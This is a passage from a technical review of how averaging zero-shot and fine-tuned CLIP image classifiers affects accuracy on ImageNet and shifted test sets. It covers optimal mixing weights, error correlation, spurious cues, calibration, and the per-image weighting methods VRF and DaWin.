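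The models' logit margins may explain this. The margin is the difference between a model's largest and second-largest logit, and its average over a test set is a rough measure of confidence. The fine-tuned model has the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model has the larger one on shifted data. A fixed α = 0.5 therefore already favours the better model somewhat on each kind of data, but not enough to make 0.5 the best choice on ImageNet.

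### How disagreements produce a peak

Because the logits are linear in α, we can follow a single disputed image along the whole path. (This derivation is ours, not a published result.) Suppose the zero-shot model prefers "crane" to "heron" by m0 and the fine-tuned model prefers "heron" to "crane" by m1. The mixture prefers "crane" as long as (1 − α)·m0 > α·m1, so it switches to "heron" at

α = m0 / (m0 + m1).

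With m0 = 3 and m1 = 1, for example, the switch comes at 0.75. Now let p be the share of images that only the fine-tuned model gets right, and q the share that only the zero-shot model gets right. If we ignore cases where a third class wins, then

accuracy(α) = A0 + p·F(α) − q·G(α).

A0 is the zero-shot accuracy, F(α) is the fraction of the p images that have switched by α, and G(α) is the same fraction for the q images. Each switch among the p images corrects a mistake and each switch among the q images introduces one, so accuracy peaks where new mistakes start to outnumber new corrections.

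A mixture can beat both models only if the model that is right also tends to have the larger lead, so that corrections come early along the path and new mistakes come late. If F and G were the same function, accuracy would be A0 + (p − q)·F(α), which stays between the two endpoint accuracies however often the models disagree.

A simple pattern with this property is F(α) = 1 − (1 − α)² and G(α) = α². Setting the slope of accuracy to zero then gives

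α* = p / (p + q), with g = (p + q)/4.

The midpoint gain depends on the total number of images that exactly one model gets right. The peak's position depends on how those images are divided between the two models, so the same total can produce an early or a late peak. The accuracy curve in this case is exactly the parabola from the earlier sections, though real switching points needn't follow the pattern assumed here.

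### The best weight for two noisy predictors

A much older calculation gives a similar result. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review, credits it to Bates and Granger (1969), who wanted to combine pairs of forecasts. Suppose that two predictors estimate the same quantity and that their errors average zero, with variances V_zs for the zero-shot model and V_ft for the fine-tuned one. If the errors are independent, the mixture's error has variance

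(1 − α)²·V_zs + α²·V_ft.

Its derivative is −2(1 − α)·V_zs + 2α·V_ft, which is zero at

α* = V_zs / (V_zs + V_ft).

Each predictor's weight is thus proportional to the other's error variance. With V_zs = 4 and V_ft = 1, the best α is 0.8 and the mixture's variance is 0.8, lower than either predictor's. The average is better than both because their errors are independent. The ratio of the variances determines where the peak falls, so two equally good predictors always get α = 0.5.

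If the errors have correlation ρ, their covariance is C = ρ·√(V_zs·V_ft), and the best weight becomes

α* = (V_zs − C) / (V_zs + V_ft − 2C).

Correlation between the classifiers' errors reduces the benefit of averaging. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* derives this for any number of unbiased classifiers. For two equally good ones, averaging halves the variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only a quarter if ρ = 0.5.

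Positive correlation also moves the peak away from 0.5, towards the better predictor. With variances of 4 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best α is 1, so mixing in the weaker predictor no longer helps. If the fine-tuned model is better in-distribution and the zero-shot model is better on shifted data, positive correlation therefore moves the two peaks further apart.

This is the projection formula from the hospital example in another form. At the first hospital the two models' errors have variances of 0.41 and 0.02 and a covariance of −0.09, which gives 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, as before. (The covariance is negative because fine-tuning overshot, leaving the two models on opposite sides of the best weights.)

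Experiments with few training images show that the error ratio affects the best α even without distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues tuned last layers on 1 to 50 images per class and averaged the results over seven datasets, all tested in-distribution. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one, and mixtures close to the zero-shot model did well. With more images, larger values of α did better. This matches the formula, in which the best α grows as the fine-tuned model's errors shrink.

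### Testing the formula with error rates

Zhu and colleagues derive the same weight for CLIP by treating each model's predicted probability as the true probability plus noise. Nobody has published the variances for the six end-to-end models, but we can use their error rates in the formula instead. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the zero-shot and fine-tuned error rates are 31.7% and 18.7%, so the predicted peak is at 31.7/50.4 = 0.63. On the shifted average, they are 41.9% and 46.2%, so the predicted peak is at 41.9/88.1 = 0.48.

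The table repeats this arithmetic, which is our own, for all six models. The gaps come from unrounded peaks.

| Model | ImageNet peak, ρ = 0 | Shifted peak, ρ = 0 | Gap, ρ = 0 | Gap, ρ = 0.5 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ALIGN | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
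| BASIC-M | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| BASIC-L | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

With independent errors, the formula puts the peaks in the right order for all six models, but the gap it predicts between them is too small, from about a fifth to just over half of the measured gap.

With ρ = 0.5, the predicted peaks for ViT-B/16 move from 0.63 to 0.75 on ImageNet and from 0.48 to 0.45 on shifted data. The gap between them matches the measured gap, though both peaks are slightly later than measured. The predicted gap is also close for ViT-L/14, but it is still too small for the other four models. We chose 0.5 only as an illustration, so the good match for CLIP isn't evidence that its errors have this correlation.

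The order of the peaks isn't strong evidence either. Independent errors would produce the usual order whenever fine-tuning reduces the error rate by a larger proportion on ImageNet than on shifted data, and we already knew that it does.

### Why the predicted gap is too small

With error rates in place of variances, the formula becomes the parabola formula again. The difference V_zs − V_ft is then Δ, and the midpoint gain is

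g = (V_zs + V_ft − 2C)/4.

Substituting these into the best weight gives 1/2 + Δ/(8g). Assuming independence is therefore equivalent to predicting a midpoint gain g of one quarter of the sum of the two error rates. For ViT-B/16, the predicted gain is 12.6 points on ImageNet and 22.0 on the shifted average, while the measured gains are 6.9 and 7.05. Across all six models, the prediction is between 1.7 and 5 times the measured gain. Overestimating g moves both predicted peaks towards 0.5.

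We can also solve for the correlation that would give the measured gain. For ViT-L/14 tuned end-to-end, it is 0.43 on ImageNet and 0.59 on the shifted average. With only the last layer tuned, it is 0.73 and 0.79. These correlations are inferred and approximate, since error rates only stand in for variances and end-to-end mixtures average weights instead of outputs. Still, we would expect a higher correlation between two classifiers that share every feature, and a higher correlation fits the smaller midpoint gain and wider gap.

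The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) suggests that the models use different cues, and its theory assumes diverse predictions. Zhu and colleagues justify assuming independence by citing the diversity that Wortsman and colleagues observed. They acknowledge, though, that the errors of a model and its fine-tuned version won't generally be uncorrelated, and they give the formula with a covariance term in an appendix. Two models can each be right on thousands of images that the other gets wrong and still share most of their mistakes, especially on mislabelled or ambiguous photographs.

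### Error rates aren't variances

Besides correlation, the difference between squared error and error rate is a problem. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the best weights under squared error depend only on the means, variances and covariances of the errors. An error rate also depends on whether each error is large enough to change the top class, so a model can be far from the true probabilities and still choose the right class.

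If we double all of the zero-shot model's logits, its predictions don't change, so its error rate and the predicted peak stay the same. But the actual peak moves, because the zero-shot model now counts for twice as much in the mixture. With last-layer tuning we can calculate the new peak exactly, since doubling those logits doubles α/(1 − α) at the peak. If ViT-L/14's peaks are at 0.875 and 0.50, they would move to 0.93 and 0.67, and the gap would shrink from 0.38 to 0.27.

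Rescaling can't reverse the order of the peaks, because it moves every value of α in the same direction and keeps the values in order. But the size of the gap depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Wortsman and colleagues rescaled ALIGN's zero-shot weights on ImageNet's training images before mixing, so its gap isn't strictly comparable with CLIP's. An overconfident fine-tuned model, whose logits are too large, would likewise move both peaks towards the zero-shot model.

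Error rates also include mistakes that no model could avoid, such as those caused by wrong labels, but Zhu's theory covers only the avoidable error. If, for illustration, 10 points of every ViT-B/16 error rate were unavoidable, the predicted peaks would be 21.7/30.4 = 0.71 on ImageNet and 31.9/68.1 = 0.47 on shifted data, and the gap would grow from 0.15 to 0.25.

### Bias, and a faulty last step

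Zhu and colleagues also set each model's bias to zero, where bias means a constant tendency to give some classes too much or too little probability. They argue that *Generalized Logit Adjustment* had already dealt with this bias, but the models in these sweeps had no such adjustment.

The formula still gives the best weight for biased predictors if we replace the variances with mean squared errors and the covariance with the average product of the two errors. But the version without a covariance is misleading when both models share a bias. For example, if we add 2 to every estimate from the independent predictors with variances of 4 and 1, their mean squared errors become 8 and 5, and that version gives an α of 8/13, or about 0.62. The best α is still 0.8, because the average has the same bias of 2 whatever α is.

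The last step of Zhu's derivation is also a problem. The paper derives a weight of E_zs/(E_zs + E_ft) for the fine-tuned model, where E is a model's error, and then describes this weight as proportional to the accuracy ratio Acc_ft/Acc_zs, which isn't true in general. If the fine-tuned model has 90% accuracy and the zero-shot model has 80%, the ratio is 1.125 and the weight is 20/30 = 0.67. Accuracies of 45% and 40% have the same ratio, but the weight is 60/115 = 0.52.

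The step matters little for Zhu's method, which sets a separate weight for each image and only requires that weight to rise as the fine-tuned model becomes relatively more accurate. It would matter if we used accuracy ratios to predict the peaks. For ViT-B/16, the error ratio orders the test sets slightly better than Δ does. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy by more points on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R (13.1 against 12.0), but it raises the error rate by a larger proportion on ImageNet-R, where the peak is at 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.25–0.30 on ImageNet-A. This is weak evidence because the two ranges overlap.

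### Why does the error ratio change?

Differing errors explain the midpoint gain well. They show why a mixture can beat both models, why the gain is smaller when the two share an encoder, and why even an unrelated classifier benefits from being averaged with CLIP. They don't explain the gap in the same way, because the two error rates are inputs to the formula.

For every 100 mistakes that zero-shot ViT-L/14 makes on ImageNet, the version with a tuned last layer makes 63. For every 100 that the zero-shot model makes on the shifted sets, the tuned version makes 103. A misleading cue could cause this change, and distorted features could also cause it with end-to-end tuning. The formula would give the same peak positions in either case.

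## Camels, cows and dogs: different cues and mismatched confidence

When a cue stops working, a model that relies on it gives a high score to the wrong class instead of becoming unsure. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, by Lin, Tan and colleagues (ICLR 2024), uses this to explain why weight averaging works. In their account, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rely on different cues, so their wrong scores tend to go to different classes.

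The example has three classes. In the training photographs, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. Two models use the animal's shape, the stable feature, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. Both models then classify a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
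| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong and their average is right, because they agree about the shape and disagree about everything else.

Suppose the fine-tuned model is the one that uses the fur. The score for "dog" is then 0.4 at every α, the score for "cow" is 0.6(1 − α) and the score for "camel" is 0.6α, so "dog" wins from α = 1/3 to α = 2/3 (the arithmetic is ours). Images like this are classified correctly only near the middle of the path, so they pull any peak in accuracy towards α = 0.5. Suppose that on some shifted dataset, only the fine-tuned model is right on 8% of images and only the zero-shot model is right on 12%. The simple pattern for disagreements from the last section puts the peak at 0.40. If the equal average also corrects 2% of images that both models get wrong, and this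 gain fades smoothly towards both ends, the peak moves to 0.43. The two peaks for the CLIP models lie on either side of 0.5, so such images would narrow the gap between them.

### How often are real averages right when both models are wrong?

Lin and colleagues sorted the images of ImageNet and the five shifted sets by whether zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, its fine-tuned version and their equal-weight average got them right. On every shifted set, the average corrected a substantial number of images that both models had got wrong. On about 0.5% of the images in each set, the average was wrong even though both models were right.

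They subtract the second rate from the first to allow for luck. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the difference is larger than the average's improvement over the better of the two models. Those improvements are 1.1 and 2.4 points, so the average must be right where both models are wrong on at least about 1.6% of ImageNet-R and 2.9% of ImageNet-A. (We calculated these two bounds ourselves. One passage in the appendix names ImageNet Sketch instead of ImageNet-A.) It also follows that the average did worse than the better model on the remaining images, which exactly one model gets right.

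The allowance for luck is probably too small. Images that both models get wrong tend to be hard, with the top few scores close together, so a small random change in the weights can flip the answer more easily than on an image both models get right. When Kiss and colleagues mixed separately trained networks, the corrections hardly seemed to come from the other network's answers. Some of the corrections here may also be unrelated to cues.

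Heat maps of the image parts that influence each prediction support the idea that the two models use different features, but they can't show whether a highlighted part is a stable feature or a cue.

### Thirty-two coloured patches

To control the cues directly, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image contains a digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matches the digit perfectly. For example, on every 5 the first patch might be white and the second yellow. In testing, each patch breaks with probability p, and a broken patch takes one of the ten colours at random. A second dataset, SingleColorMNIST, gives all 32 patches the same colour, which leaves only one cue.

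The researchers trained two small networks from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They repeated this 20 times. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| p | 32 cues: each network | 32 cues: average | One cue: each network | One cue: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8 and 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 and 55.0 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 and 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 and 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 and 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 and 19.5 | 19.3 |

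Averaging helps when there are many cues but not when there is only one. With 32 cues, blacking out single patches showed that each network relied on a different subset of the cues. Adding more networks raised accuracy, for example from 49.3% with one network to 64.9% with sixteen at p = 0.8. With one cue, sixteen networks did no better than one.

The single-cue networks seem not to have used the digits at all. Their scores almost exactly match the 55%, 37% and 19% that a network using only colour would get at these three values of p. So averaging can improve accuracy substantially by spreading reliance over more cues, even if neither model learns more about the stable feature.

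This is good evidence for a gain in the middle of the path, but little evidence about where a peak should be. The two networks learned from the same data and are equally good, so by symmetry we expect the best mixture to be near 0.5 at any p. At p = 0.1, few cues break and every network's accuracy is 100.0%, so the in-distribution curve is flat and has no peak.

### What the theory implies for the peak

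The theory has the same structure, with three classes and a model that adds up one vote from each feature it uses. Stable features always vote for the right class. On shifted data, each cue breaks with probability p, independently of the others, and a broken cue votes for one of the three classes at random, so its vote is still right a third of the time. A cue breaks for a whole class at once, so the theory's accuracy is an average over many possible shifted datasets. Lin and colleagues also assume unlimited training data, which rules out overfitting, and very little noise in the features.

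In the simplest case, each model uses two stable features and three cues, and the models share none of them. A model fails if all three cues vote for the same wrong class. If two vote for one wrong class and the third votes for the other, the right class ties with a wrong one and the model picks between them at random. Its error rate is therefore 5p³/27. (The paper's main text gives p³/9, but the proof and the simulations agree on 5p³/27.) The equal average has four stable votes and six cues, so it can err only if at least four cues agree on a wrong class, and its error rate is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729.

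| p | Each model | Equal average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 81.5 | 95.2 | 13.7 |

Raising p therefore raises the midpoint gain. That alone doesn't explain why the two accuracies peak at different points, because the theory covers only equal-weight averages and gives every model an in-distribution accuracy close to 100%.

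We can extend it to other values of α, though, and the extension is more informative (it is our own and does not come from the paper). For a model with s stable features and c cues, shifted accuracy in the general theory rises with (s + (1 − p)·c)/√c. If we weight the two models' votes by 1 − α and α, and they share no features, the same expression is highest at

α* = r1/(r0 + r1), where r = s/c + 1 − p for each model.

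In an appendix example, the zero-shot model has two stable features and four cues, and the fine-tuned model has one stable feature and six cues. The shifted peak is at 0.43 when p = 0.1, 0.40 when p = 0.5, 0.31 when p = 0.9 and 0.25 when every cue breaks. The formula is an approximation, and a rough one with only ten cues, but the best mixture clearly moves towards the model with more stable features per cue as cues become less reliable.

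So different cues can produce an early peak in shifted accuracy, but only because we assumed that fine-tuning made the model more dependent on cues. If both models had the same ratio of stable features to cues, the peak would be at 0.5 for every p. The extension also never produces a peak near 0.7, where ImageNet accuracy peaks for this CLIP model.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

The theory does better on another puzzle. For ViT-B/16, averaging weights gained more than averaging outputs on shifted data, but slightly less on ImageNet.

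When two models share a feature, it counts twice as much as an unshared one in an output average. In a weight average it counts four times as much, because the two copies add up in the encoder and again in the last layer. Weight averaging therefore does better than output averaging if the models share mostly stable features, and worse if they share mostly cues. In one simulation at p = 0.9, each model used five stable features and 20 cues, and the two shared four stable features but only one cue. The models alone scored about 94%, the output average 98.9% and the weight average 99.9%.

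The fraction of stable features that the models must share depends on p. If they use equally many features of each kind, this fraction must exceed 3(1 − p)·c/s times the shared fraction of the cues. The threshold falls to zero as p approaches 1, which is consistent with an advantage that appears only on shifted data.

Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models share more stable features than cues. They tested this indirectly, on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food. Fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach a model few useful features for those tasks, so the two models should share few useful features. As predicted, averaging their weights worked no better on these datasets than averaging their outputs.

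### Overconfidence

So far both models' scores have been on the same scale. If we triple the scores of the model that uses the fur, its answers stay the same, but the equal average for the brown dog becomes 0.8 for "dog", 0.3 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel", which is wrong. "Dog" still wins on the path, but only from α = 0.14 to 0.40.

A model is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, matches how often it is right. Lin and colleagues found that zero-shot ViT-B/16 is well calibrated but the fine-tuned version is overconfident, especially on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right on 37% of images, but its average confidence was above 70%.

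Overconfidence moves both peaks towards the zero-shot model, so it can separate them only if the fine-tuned model is more overconfident on shifted data than on ImageNet. It seems to be. When the researchers rescaled the fine-tuned model's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy on ImageNet, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 60%.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that the zero-shot model has the larger average margin on shifted data. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its own accuracy, whereas a margin is a difference between raw scores. A model with 70% confidence and 37% accuracy is therefore overconfident whatever the other model's margin is.

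The model with the larger margin can be the less confident one, because confidence depends on all the classes, while the margin depends only on the top two. For example, if the zero-shot model's top class leads ten rivals by 2 each and the rest are far behind, its confidence is 42%. If the fine-tuned model's top class leads one rival by 1.5 and the rest are far behind, its confidence is 82%.

An average over all images can also hide what happens on those where the two models disagree. For the images that only the zero-shot model gets right, Lin and colleagues took the probability each model gave to the correct class and subtracted the highest probability it gave to a wrong class. The sum of the two models' differences was negative on average, so the fine-tuned model's mistake usually outweighed the zero-shot model's correct answer.

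### BANG moves both peaks

The proposed remedy, BANG (short for "balanced averaging"), makes the model less confident by adding two common techniques to fine-tuning, label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains the model to give the right class, say, 90% of the probability instead of all of it. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. BANG then takes the usual equal average of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models' weights.

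The scores below are for ViT-B/16. We estimated the last two columns using the parabola formula, because we can't locate the peaks from the equal average's scores alone.

| Fine-tuning | Tuned: ImageNet | Tuned: shifted | Average: ImageNet | Average: shifted | ImageNet peak | Shifted peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.3 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 54.3 | 82.1 | 63.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
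| Mixup | 83.0 | 56.8 | 81.5 | 64.7 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Both | 82.9 | 56.6 | 81.6 | 64.9 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

With both techniques, the equal average gains 1.9 points on shifted data. The estimated shifted peak moves towards the fine-tuned model, as expected if overconfidence had been keeping it closer to the zero-shot model. But the ImageNet peak moves the same way and at least as far, so the gap between the peaks stays at 0.31 to 0.34. With Mixup, the equal average is 1.5 points worse on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model alone.

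It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from confidence, because Mixup makes the fine-tuned model more accurate too. The largest gain, 6.0 points, is on ImageNet-A, where the overconfidence was severe, but the fine-tuned model's own accuracy there rose by 6.9 points.

The cleanest comparison, in an appendix, uses a weaker form of label smoothing. The resulting fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate on shifted data than the plain one (53.6% against 53.8%), yet its average with the zero-shot model was 0.6 points more accurate than the plain model's. Other results are consistent with this. Training on flipped, rotated or recoloured images didn't reduce overconfidence, and it improved the average by 0.4 points at most. BANG with both techniques also correctly classified more of the images that only the zero-shot model gets right, 13.4% of all shifted images compared with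 10.6% for the plain average.

Another experiment in the appendix is less convincing than it looks. To separate calibration from accuracy, the researchers scaled down the plain fine-tuned model during averaging and chose the best scale for each shifted set. This raised shifted accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%. But the scale they chose is α itself, varied from 0.2 to 0.5. Most of the shifted sets peak below 0.5 for this model, so choosing α for each set would raise accuracy whatever causes the early peaks.

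When Lin and colleagues varied α only in the last layer and kept the encoder at an equal average, accuracy stayed at 63.0%. This counts against the simplest version of the confidence explanation, in which the only problem is that the final logits are too large. They argue that the encoder's features are also out of scale, and that rescaling the last layer can't correct them.

### Calibrating both models first

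If we average models' outputs instead of their weights, we can first correct each model's confidence. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, using 14 datasets of images, text and satellite measurements. They paired an ordinary model with one that is more robust to shift. For ImageNet, they used a fully fine-tuned CLIP and zero-shot CLIP. They divided each model's logits by a constant, chosen so that its average confidence on in-distribution data equalled its accuracy on that data, and then averaged the two models' probabilities with equal weights.

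| Method | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 88.6 | 64.3 |
| More robust model | 86.9 | 74.6 |
| Equal average, not calibrated | 89.4 | 73.1 |
| Equal average, calibrated | 90.0 | 74.7 |

Calibration improved the equal average by 0.6 points in-distribution and 1.6 points on shifted data. Choosing the weights by in-distribution accuracy, without calibration, gave similar in-distribution accuracy but only 72.1% on shifted data. We would expect this if the in-distribution peak is too far from the more robust model to suit shifted data.

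On ImageNet, the calibrated average scored 82.0%, compared with 81.7% for the fine-tuned model and 68.4% for the zero-shot model. It also matched or beat the better of the two on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. So one fixed mixture can do well on both in-distribution and shifted data without being tuned on shifted data.

The good results are more likely due to accuracy changing slowly near its peaks, so that a well-chosen point between them loses little accuracy on either distribution, than to calibration closing the gap. As we saw with averaged logits, rescaling one model moves both peaks in the same direction, which can change the size of the gap but not remove it. Averaging probabilities doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a constant chosen on in-distribution data still can't correct overconfidence that appears only under shift.

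### When calibration puts both peaks at 0.5

Kumar and colleagues also prove that an equal average is the best possible if both models are calibrated, all classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent given the true class. The probability of each class given both outputs is then proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so the in-distribution peak is exactly at α = 0.5. This holds even if one model is far more accurate, because a calibrated model that is usually right already has larger logits. The optimal weights for two noisy predictors depended on their error sizes because their outputs included no measure of confidence.

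The shifted peak depends on how well each model's confidence survives the shift. Suppose that on shifted data we would have to multiply the zero-shot model's logits by t0 and the fine-tuned model's by t1 to make them calibrated again. The same argument then puts the peak at

α* = t1/(t0 + t1).

The general formula is our own extension of the special cases in the paper. If both models become overconfident to the same degree, t0 = t1 and the peak stays at 0.5. With t0 = 0.8 and t1 = 0.4, the peak drops to 0.33. An overconfident fine-tuned model therefore produces a gap only if it is *more* overconfident under shift than the zero-shot model.

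The measurements suggest that this is common. After calibration on in-distribution data, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 points for the ordinary models and 2.3 for the more robust ones. On shifted data it grew to 11.3 points for the ordinary models and 6.8 for the more robust ones. In some cases the ordinary model was both more confident and less accurate than the more robust one.

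A model and its fine-tuned version are unlikely to be independent in this way, so we shouldn't expect real peaks to land exactly where the formula puts them. The formula still suggests that mismatched confidence is better seen as how the other faults affect the average than as a competing explanation, because a broken cue that still gets a high score makes t1 small, and distorted features could too.

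In the extreme case, the cue is reversed, so t1 is negative and the best mixture is the robust model alone. Three of the 14 datasets test this. In one, Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear over water in the training images, and the test score is the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The ordinary model scored 60.4% and the more robust one 88.1%. We calculate from the published averages that the calibrated equal average scored about 75% across the three datasets, compared with 61% for the ordinary models and 83% for the robust ones.

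## Choosing the mixture separately for each image

An image that only the zero-shot model gets right needs a small α, and one that only the fine-tuned model gets right needs a large α. Every test set contains both kinds, so any single α leaves some of them misclassified. Choosing α separately for each image could avoid these errors if we can tell which model to trust without knowing the right answer.

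### Distance to the zero-shot model's failures

Zhu and colleagues proposed such a method, variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), to remove the trade-off in their output average of the two ViT-B/16 models, which peaks at α = 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on shifted data. Using 0.3 for both costs 3.6 points on ImageNet, and using 0.5 costs 1.6 points on shifted data. (The caption of the paper's opening figure swaps these two numbers, but the full sweep agrees with the text.)

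VRF works in three steps:

1. Run both models on the training images and collect those that only the fine-tuned model gets right. Store the fine-tuned encoder's feature vector for each.
2. For a new image, compute its feature vector and measure the distance d to the stored vectors. All vectors have length 1, so d is between 0 and 2. The method uses the k-th nearest stored vector, with k equal to 0.1% of the collection, because the very nearest image might be mislabelled.
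3. Give the fine-tuned model the weight α(x) = 1/(1 + e^((d − a)/b)), and average the two models' probabilities with that weight.

The constant a is the distance at which both models have equal weight, and b controls how gradually the weight falls. Zhu and colleagues choose both constants using accuracy on held-out in-distribution data.

On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the fine-tuned model's accuracy falls relative to the zero-shot model's as the distance d grows, and the method relies on this pattern. The test images with the smallest distances mostly show similar-looking species, such as newts and butterflies, which CLIP often confuses. Those with the largest distances include tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Measuring the distance to all training images works less well, because the zero-shot model already classifies most ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

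The distances range from about 0.40 to 1.63. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the values used in the paper's illustration, we calculate that the weights range only from 0.86 down to 0.45. But this range includes 0.5, and when probabilities are averaged, an answer the fine-tuned model is certain of is always the mixture's answer at any α above 0.5. At α = 0.45, the mixture gives a different answer if the zero-shot model assigns another class a probability above about 82%. A small change in weight can therefore change the answer when the fine-tuned model is overconfident.

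### Is the trade-off gone?

Zhu and colleagues say that VRF achieves the best accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data "without the trade-offs". The table compares VRF with fixed values of α, using the same two ViT-B/16 models.

| Method | α | ImageNet | Shifted | Networks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output average | 0.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 2 |
| Output average | 0.5 | 82.2 | 60.2 | 2 |
| VRF | Varies | 82.3 | 61.8 | 2 |
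| Weight average | 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 1 |
| Weight average | 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 1 |
| Weight average | 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 | 1 |
| Weight average | 0.7 | 82.5 | 60.6 | 1 |

On ImageNet, the claim holds against the output average, because VRF matches both of the average's peaks at once without using any shifted data for tuning. On the small-photograph datasets it comes close, reaching 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on STL-10, while the output average's separate peaks are both about 98.6%.

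Weight averaging is a harder baseline for VRF to beat. At α = 0.6, it matches VRF on both in-distribution and shifted data while running one network instead of two. At α = 0.4, its shifted accuracy is 1.7 points higher than VRF's. The paper reports that VRF beats weight averaging by 1.2 points on shifted data, but most of that advantage comes from choosing α on in-distribution data.

VRF's settings also involve a trade-off, though a much smaller one than the output average's. Over the values of a and b in the paper's grid, ImageNet accuracy varies only from 82.1% to 82.3%, while shifted accuracy varies from 61.2% to 62.2%. Lowering a from 1.5 to 1.4, which favours the zero-shot model, gains about 0.4 points on shifted data and loses about 0.1 on ImageNet.

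### Different images or different test sets?

VRF could improve the average by finding the right mixture for individual images within a test set, or merely by recognising sketches and cartoons as a group and giving them all a smaller α. Only the first would show that a test set's peak is an average over images that need different mixtures.

We can separate the two using Zhu's sweep (the comparison is ours). If we choose the best fixed α for each shifted set, the output average scores 62.3%, half a point more than VRF. Recognising which test set an image comes from would therefore be enough to explain VRF's gain.

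That comparison is slightly unfair to VRF, because the fixed values were chosen on the test data. When Zhu and colleagues also tuned a and b separately on each test set, VRF reached 62.9% and beat the best fixed α on all five sets, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Choosing the mixture per image seems to help within a test set, but only by about half a point on average.

Mixing the two models also matters more than sorting images into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues tried five standard detectors of unfamiliar images, using the fine-tuned model for images that looked familiar and the zero-shot model for the rest. The best of the five detectors gave 58.4% accuracy on shifted data, the same as the zero-shot model alone. Replacing VRF's smooth weight with an all-or-nothing choice based on the same distance also gave 58.4%.

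### If we knew the right answers

To test how much a better rule could gain, *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the true label to set the mixture. If the zero-shot model assigns probability p0 to the correct class and the fine-tuned model assigns it p1, the image gets α = p1/(p0 + p1), and *DaWin* averages the two models' weights with that α. If p0 is 0.9 and p1 is 0.1, α is 0.1.

| How α is chosen, ViT-B/32 | Average shifted accuracy |
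|---|---|
| One α for all data, from in-distribution validation | 51.0 |
| Best α for each test set | 55.0 |
| Separate α for each image, using its label | 60.6 |

On ImageNet, using the labels raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.4%. Oh and colleagues also found that the α with the lowest loss varied widely between images. Its standard deviation was between 0.28 and 0.34 on every test set, compared with 0.29 for values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

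This supports the idea that the single accuracy peak averages over images with different best mixtures, but it doesn't show that a practical method can find the best mixture for each image. Suppose two classifiers are each right on a random half of the images, independently of each other. Using the label to pick the right one gives 75% accuracy, even though nothing in the images indicates which classifier to trust. Some of the gain from 55.0% to 60.6% may likewise come from using the label to choose.

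### Trusting the less uncertain model

DaWin itself replaces the label with each model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. If H0 and H1 are the entropies of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, then

α(x) = e^(−H1) / (e^(−H0) + e^(−H1)).

A model that splits its probability evenly among n classes has e^(−H) = 1/n. If the fine-tuned model splits its probability evenly between two classes and the zero-shot model among three, the weights are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/3, so α is 0.6.

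Building a new network for every image would be slow, so DaWin sorts the images into a few groups with similar α and builds one averaged network per group. It still runs both original models on every image, so each image passes through three networks. By default, it also adjusts α using the average entropies of the whole unlabelled test set, so it isn't purely a per-image method.

| Model | Fixed α: ImageNet | Fixed α: shifted | DaWin: ImageNet | DaWin: shifted |
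|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.1 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 54.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 73.2 | 86.9 | 76.0 |

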